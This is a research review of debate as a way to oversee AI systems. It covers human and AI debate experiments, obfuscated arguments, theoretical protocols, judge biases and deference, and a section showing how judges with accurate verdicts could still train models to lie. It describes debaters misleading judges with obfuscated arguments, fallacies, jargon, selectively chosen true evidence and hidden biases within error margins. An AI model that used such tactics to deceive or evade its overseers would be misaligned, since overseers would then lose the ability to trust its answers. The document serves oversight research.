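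The experiment provides less evidence about whether judges of debates would reach the truth. There was no answer key, so changing someone's opinion was neither right nor wrong, and participants earned nothing for being accurate. Nobody argued for the other side, so a participant was in much the same position as a judge in consultancy.

In that position, people were bad at noticing falsehoods. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. This is good evidence that people cannot safely supervise a persuasive AI system just by talking to it. Debate is supposed to remedy this kind of weakness, because an opponent can point out which claims are false.

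It is harder to say whether an opponent could keep up. Listing a dozen doubtful claims usually takes less space than rebutting them, so under equal word limits some would go unanswered. A judge impressed by the number of claims might then favour the side that made more. But a judge who sees the opponent refute two or three claims may stop believing the rest. Hackenburg and colleagues could not observe either effect, and they did not measure whether AI's advantage over people is greater for true positions or for false ones. Debate's accuracy depends on that difference, so a general rise in persuasiveness does not by itself make debate more or less accurate.

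### Debaters at full strength

Nobody can say what a perfect debate about a short story would look like, but a computer can work out perfect play in a small enough game. Researchers have since rebuilt the pixel game of Irving and colleagues to make this possible. The judge is a small image classifier that sees only four of a picture's 36 cells. In consultancy, one agent names what the picture shows and picks all four cells to support its answer. In debate, the agent names an answer and picks two of the cells, and an opponent picks the other two to undermine it. A program searches the possible choices to find the best move for each side, so it misses no winning strategy.

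The researchers could also weaken the agents gradually by making them choose at random from a growing share of their best moves, which gave a scale of skill from random to perfect. They measured how often the first agent, whose only goal was to convince the judge, named the correct answer.

When the judge was a classifier trained on randomly chosen cells, consultancy became less accurate as the consultant grew more skilled. Its accuracy fell on all six sets of pictures, by 3 to 23 points between random and perfect play, because a skilled consultant found rare combinations of cells that fooled the judge. Debate's accuracy changed little, ending between 4 points lower and 2 points higher. With perfect play, debate was 5 to 23 points more accurate than consultancy.

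That matches half of the 2023 argument. Skill harmed consultancy but did not noticeably improve debate. At equal skill, debate was at most about 3 points better than an agent that averaged the judge's verdicts over randomly chosen cells. The opponent stopped the first debater from exploiting the judge's mistakes but added little else.

When the researchers let the judge learn from games against perfect players, even this benefit disappeared. On handwritten digits, consultancy reached 94.4% accuracy with a judge that could see the agent's answer. Debate reached 93.4% to 94.1% when each side picked its two cells together, and about 89% when the sides alternated single cells. As with Arnesen's trained judge, skilled consultants reduced accuracy much less once the judge had learned how to respond to them.

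Debate could help more with stories than with these pictures. Four random cells of a handwritten digit are often enough to identify it, but four random lines of a story almost never explain why a character accepted a mission. Most of the difficulty is in finding the right lines, so an opponent who wants to find them should help the judge more. But the agents in the picture game could only reveal cells, while debaters with a story can also offer the judge a false interpretation of a genuine quote, and nobody has a way to search through all the possible false interpretations.

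## Questions that no short quotation can settle

Judges in the human debates saw very little of the stories. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, and the debaters revealed 3.5% of that, about 970 characters or roughly 170 words, over an average of 2.7 rounds. Michael and colleagues find this promising for questions that draw on much larger bodies of knowledge, which no judge could learn in full.

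The figure shows that a judge can often decide correctly without reading the source if two people who have read it compete to choose the excerpts. But it also depends on the kind of question asked. The decisive evidence had to be short enough to quote, and the judge had to see why it mattered. Michael and colleagues had removed questions that a sentence or two could answer, so debaters usually had to combine passages, though a few were enough.

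All the texts were short stories, so the study can't show whether a larger source would need more quotation. A judge who saw 970 characters from a thousand stories' worth of text would see 0.0035% of it. That might be enough if one document contained a confession, but far too little if the answer depended on a pattern across all the documents.

### The physics debates at OpenAI

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup*, describe human debates they ran at OpenAI in 2019. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team had also tried hiding a text from the judge, but settled on physics partly because its concepts are unfamiliar and confusing to a layperson. The judges could read the whole question, so they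 faced a capability gap rather than a lack of access to the text.

The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Their first debates, in free text, did not work reliably even when very smart judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and exploited vague wording. In a debate about a melting iceberg, for example, a dishonest debater could use "the iceberg" to mean either the ice alone or the ice plus the air inside it, depending on which claim was under attack.

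The team therefore changed the rules so that each debater had to split their case into a few short claims. The opponent objected to one of them, and each round dealt only with the objection raised in the one before, until the judge had a single narrow point to decide. Debaters could also cross-examine an earlier version of their opponent, who did not know how the debate had gone since and so could not adjust the answer to fit it.

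These rules seemed to help against evasion and ambiguity, but the team then found a problem they could not fix. Barnes was arguing both sides of a question about which of two pipes squirts water further. She believed that without friction both had to squirt equally far, because otherwise a perpetual motion machine would be possible. For the other side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say where.

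Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), named this kind of case an obfuscated argument, a long argument that both debaters may know is wrong although neither can show which step fails. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct one for every physics question they had been studying.

They also gave a recipe, which is easiest to follow in formal logic. A debater who has to defend a false answer picks some statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then claims both that A is true and that A implies the answer. Exactly one of these claims must be false, but if nobody knows whether A is true, nobody knows which. The debater can then split each claim in the same way. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and 127 of them are true.

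### An argument with 100 steps

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must hold, and each is 99% likely to be sound independently of the others. The chance that the whole argument is sound is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

An opponent who says that the argument is probably wrong is therefore right. But if the opponent challenges one step, the challenge fails 99 times out of 100, and a failure raises the chance that the argument is sound only from 36.6% to 37.0%. Even if the judge knew that the argument had a flaw, a step picked at random would contain one only about one time in 63 (own calculations).

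The judge can't reject an argument just for being long, because some true conclusions need long arguments. Barnes and Christiano drew up partial honest arguments for two of their physics questions. Each had more than 20 claims, with much of the argument still unexpanded, and an error in any of many claims could have undermined the whole. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. A dishonest opponent can object that such an argument must contain a mistake somewhere, which is the same objection an honest opponent makes to an obfuscated argument.

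Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold up unless they contain many flaws. They suspected that many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

Their evidence shows that a skilled person can build these arguments on several questions. It doesn't show how often such arguments would deceive a judge, because the team was looking for weaknesses and did not count wins and losses. They also did not systematically check whether other physicists could find the flaws.

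### Why the story debates escaped the problem

Michael and colleagues report that obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in their debates. Their review of 24 debates with wrong verdicts supports this, since they judged only one (4%) to be hard for an attentive judge to follow.

They list several differences that might explain it. The OpenAI debates followed a rigid structure, had no certified quotes and did not let the judge join the discussion. They were also small experiments on tricky questions, meant to find the limits of debate.

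The source of evidence seems to be a more important reason than the rigid structure. A false account of a story usually conflicts with some passage, and an opponent who has the story can search for it. In the physics debates, the flaw was in the reasoning, and there was no text to search. Barnes and Christiano also found that debaters could use the same trick without the rigid structure, in free text, although it was less clear how much it helped there because a dishonest debater had easier tactics.

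The students may also never have tried obfuscation. They had little practice at arguing for wrong answers, and 750 characters per turn left them little room for a 100-step argument. Michael and colleagues recommend watching for obfuscation when people debate harder questions.

They also suggest a defence. A judge who can't follow a debate can report a probability near 50%, and in the worst case can side only with a debater who has proved a point. This would stop obfuscated arguments from winning, but the judge could no longer treat a claim as reliable just because the opponent failed to refute it, and much of debate's appeal depends on that inference.

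### What the theorems promise

Theorists have tried to say exactly when a limited judge can trust a debate. Irving and colleagues started with an example in which Alice states how many primes there are below a million and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too. Bob picks that half, Alice divides it again, and after about 20 divisions they disagree about a single number. The judge checks the addition and whether that number is prime.

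Their theorem generalises this to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. For any such problem, there is a debate that an efficient judge can decide correctly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge needs to look at very little of the debate. If a circuit of a million logical operations can compute the answer, the judge has to inspect at most about 23 bits of the transcript (calculated from their formula).

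The 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. In the prime example, Bob has to know which half is wrong. If he has to guess at each of 20 divisions, his chance of following a single error to the end is about one in a million. A debater who makes an obfuscated argument exploits this weakness.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) removed the assumption that the honest side has unlimited computing power. In their protocols, the honest side can win with a feasible amount of computing, even against a liar with no limits. The judge decides only a fixed number of small points, however long the argument is. A person judging a contract written by an AI system might need to look at only a few sentences. But the debater must be able to write out the whole argument in steps that people could check.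 *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that this written argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own computation is short. The alternative is to explore the argument piece by piece, which brings back the risk of obfuscation.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, responded by making Alice, rather than Bob, find the flaw. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob only estimates how probable each one is. Alice must then pick a claim and say whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither can find a mistake, Bob wins. In the 100-step argument, Bob could call every step 99% likely. If Alice doesn't know where the flaws are either, she can't show that any of his estimates is wrong, and the resulting 37% probability for the whole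 argument counts against her.

But a true argument can lose in the same way. If all 100 steps are correct, lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99% still brings the conclusion down to 37%. The guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore covers only questions for which she can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, since an argument that depends so precisely on many fuzzy human judgements deserves suspicion. An early version of their paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of them later corrected by changing the definition of stability.

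*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose Alice claims that most of the papers in a field support some statistical assumption. If she says that two-thirds of them do, but no more than half actually do, then at least a quarter of the papers she is counting on don't support it. Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching her by checking one of those papers at random. If she instead claims 50 papers out of 99, a single false one could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol lets Bob object that such an argument is too sensitive, in which case Alice loses.

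The guarantee is also stronger than in the 2025 protocol. It holds for each question and not just on average, and the honest strategy doesn't depend on what the opponent does. But the protocol needs many more debates when arguments have many layers. With a one in four chance at each of five layers, Bob follows the lie through all five only once in 1,024 debates (own calculation), so the debaters would have to repeat the debate thousands of times to be confident of catching it. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses people only for their verdicts and assumes nothing about how they reach them.

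### Why the story debates do not test the theorems

These theorems all state that honesty wins if the debaters play well enough and the smallest claims are judged correctly. The debates over hidden stories met neither condition, because both the debaters and the judges made mistakes. The results of these debates are therefore compatible with the theorems whether judges did well or badly.

The 2023 study's rules also differed from those of the theoretical protocols. In the protocols, a debate narrows to one small claim that decides the outcome, whereas the study's judges weighed the whole transcript. Michael and colleagues also dropped the original proposal's rule that anyone caught lying should lose, because honest debaters make mistakes. In at least one debate, the honest debater lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

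The theorems also describe how the effort of debaters and judges grows as problems get larger. The debaters could read the whole of each story, and the stories were too similar in length to show any such growth. The test would be more relevant if it used longer sources or longer chains of reasoning and measured whether honest debaters could still find the flaw.

Experiments can also test whether the theorems' assumptions are realistic. The story debates provide a little evidence that people can judge small claims when they can see a genuine quote. The OpenAI debates are less encouraging about stability, since even the honest arguments about puzzles from a popular book were long and easy to upset.

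### Knowledge without a short justification

An expert may also know something without having an argument for it. Barnes and Christiano's working hypothesis was that there are broadly two ways to know things, by reasoning step by step and by learning patterns from data. Debate is designed to check the first. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may have a reliable feeling that one way of setting up a new problem will get messy and another won't, but can't turn that feeling into steps a layperson could check. Barnes wrote in reply to a reader that debate probably doesn't work very well for supervising knowledge learned from patterns in data.

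The OpenAI team avoided questions of this type. They had tried one about the odd behaviour of a slinky, where videos clearly showed what happens but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a compelling explanation. That question would be easy in a debate with evidence, because the judge could watch the video. Questions are harder when neither an explanation nor a single piece of evidence can settle them.

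Language has many such cases, and Michael and colleagues list linguistic knowledge among their examples. Fluent English speakers say "a big red house" and not "a red big house", but few can state a rule. Suppose a judge who knows no English has to decide which is normal. One debater could quote ten sentences that put size before colour, and the other could quote ten exceptions. All twenty quotes might be genuine, and no quotation could show the judge which set is typical.

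Irving and colleagues considered evidence spread over many examples. If two debaters disagree about the average of a large dataset, they can divide it into smaller and smaller parts, as with the primes, until they disagree about one entry. This works for counts and averages as long as the judge can understand how the debaters divide the data. Irving and colleagues were less sure about evidence that people combine in more complicated ways. An AI system may also have learned a pattern from text it can no longer reproduce, in which case the debaters would have no dataset to divide.

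Unfamiliar concepts are less of an obstacle when they are formal. Someone who has never heard of a "forgetful functor" can still check a deduction that uses the term, if the debaters agree on the premises. But experts often use concepts that nobody has formalised, and Irving and colleagues expected debates about these to be difficult.

Most theory on scalable oversight assumes that an AI system's advantage is computational. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory should centre on learning instead, and that even a superhuman system is unlikely to solve the worst cases of the hardest problems in classes like PSPACE. If that is right, the strongest theorems apply to an advantage that AI systems may never have, and there is much less theory about the knowledge they do gain from data.

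According to Bowman, this research aims for every answer that people rely on to rest eventually on something a person fully understood. Answers based on learned patterns may not meet that standard. Barnes and Christiano suggested looking for ways to trust what a model has learned from its training data without checking each answer by debate. The alternative is to do without such answers, which Irving and colleagues thought might sometimes be wise, because a system whose answers nobody can explain may be less trustworthy. But the same policy applied to people would mean ignoring a fluent speaker's corrections whenever the speaker couldn't give the rule behind them.

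## Judges with prior beliefs and questions without an agreed answer

The judges in the 2023 study began almost every debate undecided, and the researchers could look up the right answer at the end. People who supervise AI systems, by contrast, will often have views about medicine, economics or the system itself before a debate begins, and on some questions nobody will be able to tell them afterwards whether they judged correctly.

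### What an opinion does to a debate

A prior belief is the probability the judge gives each answer before hearing any argument. For an ideally rational judge, Bayes' rule gives its effect:

odds after the debate = odds before the debate × strength of the evidence

The odds are the probability of the correct answer divided by the probability of the wrong one. Suppose a debate moves an undecided judge from 50% to 84%, the accuracy that Michael and colleagues measured with human debaters. The strength of its evidence is then 0.84/0.16, or 5.25. The table shows what probability judges who started with other beliefs would give the correct answer after the same debate (own calculations).

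| Probability of the correct answer before | Probability after |
|---|---|
| 80% | 95% |
| 50% | 84% |
| 20% | 57% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 5% | 22% |

A judge who initially gives the correct answer less than about a 16% chance still chooses the wrong one. This judge has not reasoned badly, and asking for more evidence was sensible if the original belief was well founded. Real debates vary in strength, so the table only illustrates the mechanism.

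Real judges may do worse than the table suggests because of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. A biased judge treats an unwelcome argument as weaker than it is, so the multiplier shrinks when the judge most needs it to be large. The 2023 study could not detect either effect because nearly all its judges started with the same prior belief.

### Guessing what the question's author meant

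Fiction is also unusual because its answer key records what the question's writer and most careful readers took the story to mean. For example, there is no fact about why the Soviet agent Pashkov sold arms to the Cubans beyond what the story supports. A judge is therefore in effect guessing what the question's writer had in mind.

This usually makes no difference, but it matters when both answers are defensible. For example, a spy might want scapegoats and also enjoy causing the Americans trouble. Which of these was "the" reason depends partly on how one reads the question, so a debater with weaker evidence can argue about how to read it.

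Michael and colleagues discuss ambiguous questions and the possibility that debaters will lead a judge into a framing that goes against the judge's interests. In a story debate, this can at worst lead to a lower place on a leaderboard. But suppose a patient asks whether a knee operation is worthwhile, and both debaters treat this as a question about pain after one year. The patient may care more about being able to kneel in the garden. A debater has a motive to object to the framing only if objecting would help it win, so a framing that neither debater has reason to attack can go unchallenged throughout the debate. The verdict might then be correct about pain but fail to answer the question the patient meant to ask.

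### Debates about real-world claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on COVID-19 and climate change, subjects on which people already have strong views. They compared human and AI judges who held mainstream beliefs with those who held sceptical ones. According to Carro and colleagues, debate did better than consultancy in these tests, and AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds were more accurate than human judges or AI judges without such a persona.

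The claims had to be verifiable from reliable sources. That is a reasonable rule, but on controversial subjects people also disagree about which sources are reliable. Someone who distrusts health authorities will distrust an answer key based on their statements. If debate moves this person towards the key, the researchers can count that as an improvement only because they trust those sources.

Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which most people have weaker opinions, such as mirror molecules, exoplanets and supersonic aircraft. For each of ten topics, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Participants first said what they believed on a general question, such as whether anyone has built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in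 the 1970s, or that it paid for exploratory research in that decade and gave up. After reading a debate, they chose again.

Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and each wrote three turns of at most 100 words. Participants had agreed not to look anything up. The five experiments had 507 participants in total, but the main comparison is between 92 people who judged debates and 80 who judged consultancies.

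| Judges | Number | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the debates, 19 judges changed from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 changed the other way (calculated from the published percentages). The improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). In the consultancies, where judges heard only one expert, 16 changed to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a larger increase than in debate.

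This is good evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but the judges' final accuracy was poor. Anyone who relied on their verdicts would accept a false statement about 42 times in 100. With only 92 judges, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 47% to 68% (own calculation), so they may have ended no better than chance. The judges started below 50% because the false statements were deliberately plausible and about half the judges held a general belief that supported them. Most of the judges with that belief were still wrong after the debate.

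The comparison with consultancy is also uncertain. The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. It finished nine points ahead, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.24, own calculation), although the difference between the two groups' changes is larger.

Using only the most confident verdicts would not solve the problem. Carro and colleagues pooled the debate judges with others who had judged a debate before a group discussion. Judges who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but they were only slightly more than a quarter of this pool.

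Combining judges' votes helped more. When the researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and gave extra weight to confident votes, the groups were right 65.3% of the time. They formed these groups after the experiment, using votes cast before any discussion. In a separate condition, judges discussed the debate with one another, and their accuracy stayed at about 62 to 63% while their confidence rose.

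The lack of trustworthy evidence probably explains much of the gap between this result and the 84% in the story debates. In the debate on supersonic flight, one debater wrote that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other, writing at the same time, claimed that nobody had developed aircraft that could reliably fly that fast for commercial use, and that a government cannot ban something that doesn't exist. Without certified quotes, the judges had to choose between two confident assertions. They also couldn't question the debaters or ask for another round.

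The answer key is another possible source of error, because Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and no specialists checked them. One general statement counted as true is that 3D printing has enabled people to fabricate human organs. An informed person might reject it, depending on how complete printed tissue must be to count as an organ.

Results with AI judges were mixed. Most did well before reading anything, probably because the relevant facts were in their training data. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and from 72.3% to 47.5% for the small open model Gemma-3-4B.

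Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate if the belief was true and slightly less accurate if it was false, as though debate had reinforced the belief. But the researchers had told the model both to answer from its assigned perspective and to change its mind if the reasons were strong enough, and they acknowledge that these instructions may conflict. A model that keeps to its assigned view may only be obeying the first instruction, so the results are weak evidence about how people with real convictions would judge.

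### Beliefs about the adviser

A supervisor with no opinion about a question may still have a strong one about the AI system that answered it. In the story debates, the judge knew nothing about the two debaters that suggested which was more likely to be right. In ordinary use, people can often see or guess which answer a model prefers, and they know the model is usually right.

In the table of prior beliefs, a judge who thinks a model is right 90% of the time gives the truth only a 10% chance when the model is wrong. A debate of the strength assumed there raises that chance to 37%, so the judge still sides with the model. The judge would accept the model's answer whichever way such a debate went.

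Recchia and colleagues studied this kind of deference in *Confirmation bias*. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which they knew was usually but not always right. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers, in effect a one-turn debate with no replies.

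People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, and the others were right 69% of the time. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done at least as well by accepting its first answer.

*Confirmation bias* reports that people who read arguments for both sides moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when the model was wrong, which is when supervision is most useful. However, the researchers had not planned the analysis of these cases in advance, and each person saw only one question that the model got wrong. They found no clear sign that these participants were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, so the arguments may mostly have made people more sceptical in general.

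In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they read an answer from GPT-4, then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to look up. This group was right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the group without the list and 75% for GPT-4's answers. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even when they were wrong.

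It is discouraging that 20 minutes with the internet was not enough to correct a model that was wrong a quarter of the time. However, neither experiment included debaters who replied to each other, and *Confirmation bias* states that its results provide little evidence about stronger methods.

The same researchers also found signs of deference in the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, where people with a chat assistant had done better than people or the model alone. On the factual questions, participants who ended with the right answer sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with the wrong one. *Confirmation bias* suggests that some participants answered when they knew the subject and otherwise accepted what the assistant told them. This pattern did not appear in the reading task, where few people could have known the answer already. Harder questions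 may also have led to longer conversations.

A judge who defers to the model can score well while the model is usually right, but won't find its mistakes. One remedy is to hide which answer the model prefers. The judge then starts undecided, as in the story debates, but loses information that is usually correct. Hiding the preference therefore makes sense when the aim is to catch errors, but may reduce accuracy when the aim is to get the best answer now.

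### Style and the choice of true evidence

Even an undecided judge can respond to features of an argument that are unrelated to its truth. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured this with four detective stories with known culprits. Language models argued for the guilt of either the culprit or an innocent character whom many readers had suspected. The judges learned about each case only from the debate.

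The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgment. They made some speeches longer, filled others with professional-sounding jargon, and added logical fallacies to a third group. In a fourth group, they tried to use anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first information they receive. There were 64 manipulated debates and 4 plain ones, and each of 369 people judged one debate.

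The manipulations moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four types ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The researchers rewrote the true side as often as the false one, so the result is a change in who wins, not a fall in accuracy. Accuracy would fall if debaters defending false answers used these techniques more often or more effectively. If both sides used them, the effects might cancel out.

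Two features of the design make it hard to say how large the effect would be in a real debate. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved the verdict of at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and moved none the other way. This favours manipulations that work, although training a debater to win would do the same. More importantly, they left the opponent's speeches unchanged. The opponent was still replying to the plain version, so it had no chance to point out a fallacy or object to the jargon, which is how debate is supposed to help.

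Some evidence suggests that pointing out a manipulation would help. Among participants who correctly identified the manipulated side, 48% voted for it, compared with 63% of the others. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, so some participants may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

Judges were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of speaking order. But the order was fixed within each story, and the true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the difference could arise because the latter two were harder. The simultaneous opening statements in the 2023 study are a sensible precaution either way.

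A debater can also influence a judge while saying only true things and winning only when it should. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. If there are many sound ways to show that it is, a debater who wants the judge to blame the maintenance crew can choose evidence of neglect. The verdict on safety is correct, but the judge also forms a view about who is at fault, which nobody examined.

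The paper models this mathematically, based on one of the theoretical debate protocols. In each round, a debater reports a probability, and the opponent can challenge a report that is too far from the truth. Reports can never be perfectly precise, so the protocol allows a small margin of error. Within this margin, the debater raises every report if some hidden fact is true and lowers it if the fact is false.

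No single report exposes the debater, but the pattern across many rounds reveals the hidden fact. If the shift is Δ and there are T rounds, the information the judge could extract grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until there is nothing left to reveal. If the debater halves the shift, it therefore needs four times as many rounds to send the same message, but its chance of winning hardly changes.

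The proposed defence lets the opponent add up the errors over many rounds. Random errors tend to cancel out, so a consistent bias becomes easier to detect. Checking 100 rounds together would reveal a bias about a tenth the size of the smallest one detectable in a single round (own calculation from the published bound), but it would give the judge more work.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* contains no experiment, and its measure counts information in the transcript whether or not the judge notices it. In the model, that information is also true. The result therefore proves that debaters have some freedom even when verdicts are correct, but not that they would use it to mislead anyone. It does identify an effect that judge accuracy would miss, since checking the verdict on the bridge's safety would not show what the judge came to believe about the maintenance crew.

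### Four kinds of question

What researchers can learn from any of these experiments depends on who knows the answer, and when. The table divides questions into four kinds.

| Kind of question | Example | Possible measure of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Someone already knows the answer | Did the United States ban supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s? | Agreement with an answer key |
| People can check the answer later | Will this bridge need major repairs within five years? | Agreement with the outcome, after a wait |
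| Nobody will ever be able to check | Would the bridge have lasted if the council had repaired it sooner? | None |
| The answer turns on values | Should the council repair the bridge or keep the library open? | None |

The 2023 story debates belong to the first kind, but only because the researchers treated careful readers' agreement as the truth. The experiments by Rahman and colleagues, Carro and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues also belong to the first kind, as do those in *Confirmation bias*. Anyone can already look up the answer to Carro and colleagues' question about the number of quantum computers in 2030, because the answer key records only what the consulting firm McKinsey has estimated.

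None of these experiments used the second kind, questions whose answers people can check later. Such questions would be valuable because the researchers would not know the answers either, so judges could not succeed by guessing what a question writer was thinking. The drawbacks are that researchers must wait for the answer and that acting on a verdict can make it impossible to check. If the judge decides that the bridge is unsafe and the council closes it, nobody finds out whether it would have held.

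For questions that nobody can check, researchers can test debate on similar questions with known answers, but they have to assume that it works equally well on the others. They could also see whether several judges reach the same verdict, but judges can agree for bad reasons. When Carro and colleagues let three judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discuss a debate, the judges moved towards agreement whether or not the majority was right. Those in the minority changed their answers about three times as often as those in the majority (25.1% against 8.2%). Judges with a true assigned belief gave in to a majority more often than those with a false one, although that difference may be due to chance.

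Accuracy can't be measured on questions about values either, but here the reason is that well-informed people can reasonably disagree about the answers. Carro and colleagues left such questions out because a change in a judge's opinion would not show that the judgment had improved. Hackenburg and colleagues asked about such policy proposals in their persuasion experiments, and could measure only how far opinions moved. An experimenter could still check whether a debate left people better informed about the facts, or whether they stood by their choice a month later, but neither result would show that the choice was right.

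Most practical decisions combine these kinds of question. Whether a bridge is safe depends on the load at which it would fail, which engineers can estimate, and on how much risk the public should bear, which they cannot settle by calculation. Debate might help with the estimate. On the question of risk, an opponent can point out a consequence the judge overlooked, but if the judge understands the consequences and accepts them, the opponent has no error to expose.

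Michael has argued that truthful answers would still not settle what a person wants. In Irving and colleagues' example of choosing between a holiday in Alaska and one in Bali, the judge could check the claims about passports with the passport office. But someone who knows the prices, the temperatures and the passport delivery times still has to choose between a glacier and a beach, and no expert knows better than the traveller which they would prefer.

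## Whether accurate verdicts would train honest models

In the 2023 study, the researchers decided which answer each student debater would defend. The students could learn to argue better, but they never had to decide whether to tell the truth. An AI system trained by debate would choose its own answers, and training would make it more likely to give the kinds of answers the judge had rewarded. Whether it became truthful would depend on which answers win on each kind of question, which a judge's overall accuracy indicates only roughly.

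### How an accurate judge can reward lying

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about stories, each with two possible answers, and an opponent always defends the other one. For 20 of the questions, the wrong answer is the more obvious one, as it was in the debate about why Pashkov sold arms to the Cubans. The judge is right 40% of the time on these tempting questions and 95% of the time on the rest. The judge's overall accuracy is:

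0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.84

This matches the accuracy that Michael and colleagues measured. The table shows how many debates the model would win on average.

| What the model does | Wins on 20 tempting questions | Wins on 80 others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always tells the truth | 8 | 76 | 84 |
| Lies only on tempting questions | 12 | 76 | 88 |
| Always lies | 12 | 4 | 16 |

If the model can recognise the tempting questions, training will push it to lie on them, and a fifth of its answers will be false. The judge will still be right 84% of the time, so an experimenter who tracks only judge accuracy will see no change.

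If the judge's errors instead fell at random, the true answer would win 84% of the time on every question, and lying would never be the better strategy. Even a judge who was right only 60% of the time would reward honesty more often than lying, although the model would need more debates to learn this. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, likewise expect random errors to average out during training and worry only about systematic ones.

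Some of the errors in the 2023 study look systematic, such as those where the dishonest debater played on a false intuition. That doesn't show that lying would be a good strategy on such questions, because nobody counted how often the same tactic failed. Carro and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their experiments. Because their debaters argued for assigned statements, the results describe how judges do on average, and judges might do worse on claims a debater had picked to exploit them.

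### The agent score difference

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing oversight methods. They imagine a procedure called OpenTrust, in which a model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who trusted it would be right just as often. But the model would get the same reward for a lie, so OpenTrust provides no oversight.

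Their alternative, the agent score difference, compares what a model earns by arguing for the true answer with what it earns by arguing for the false one:

agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after the model has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after the model has argued for that one. These come from separate sessions, so they need not add up to 1. If the judge assigns 80% to a truthful model's answer and 60% to a lying model's answer, the difference is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29 with natural logarithms. At zero, lying is rewarded as much as telling the truth, and below zero it is rewarded more.

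The table shows the measure for OpenTrust and for the human experts of 2023. The figures for the experts use the share of verdicts each side won instead of the judges' stated probabilities (own calculations).

| Procedure | *p*(true) | *p*(false) | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTrust | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Human consultancy | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Human debate | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.66 |

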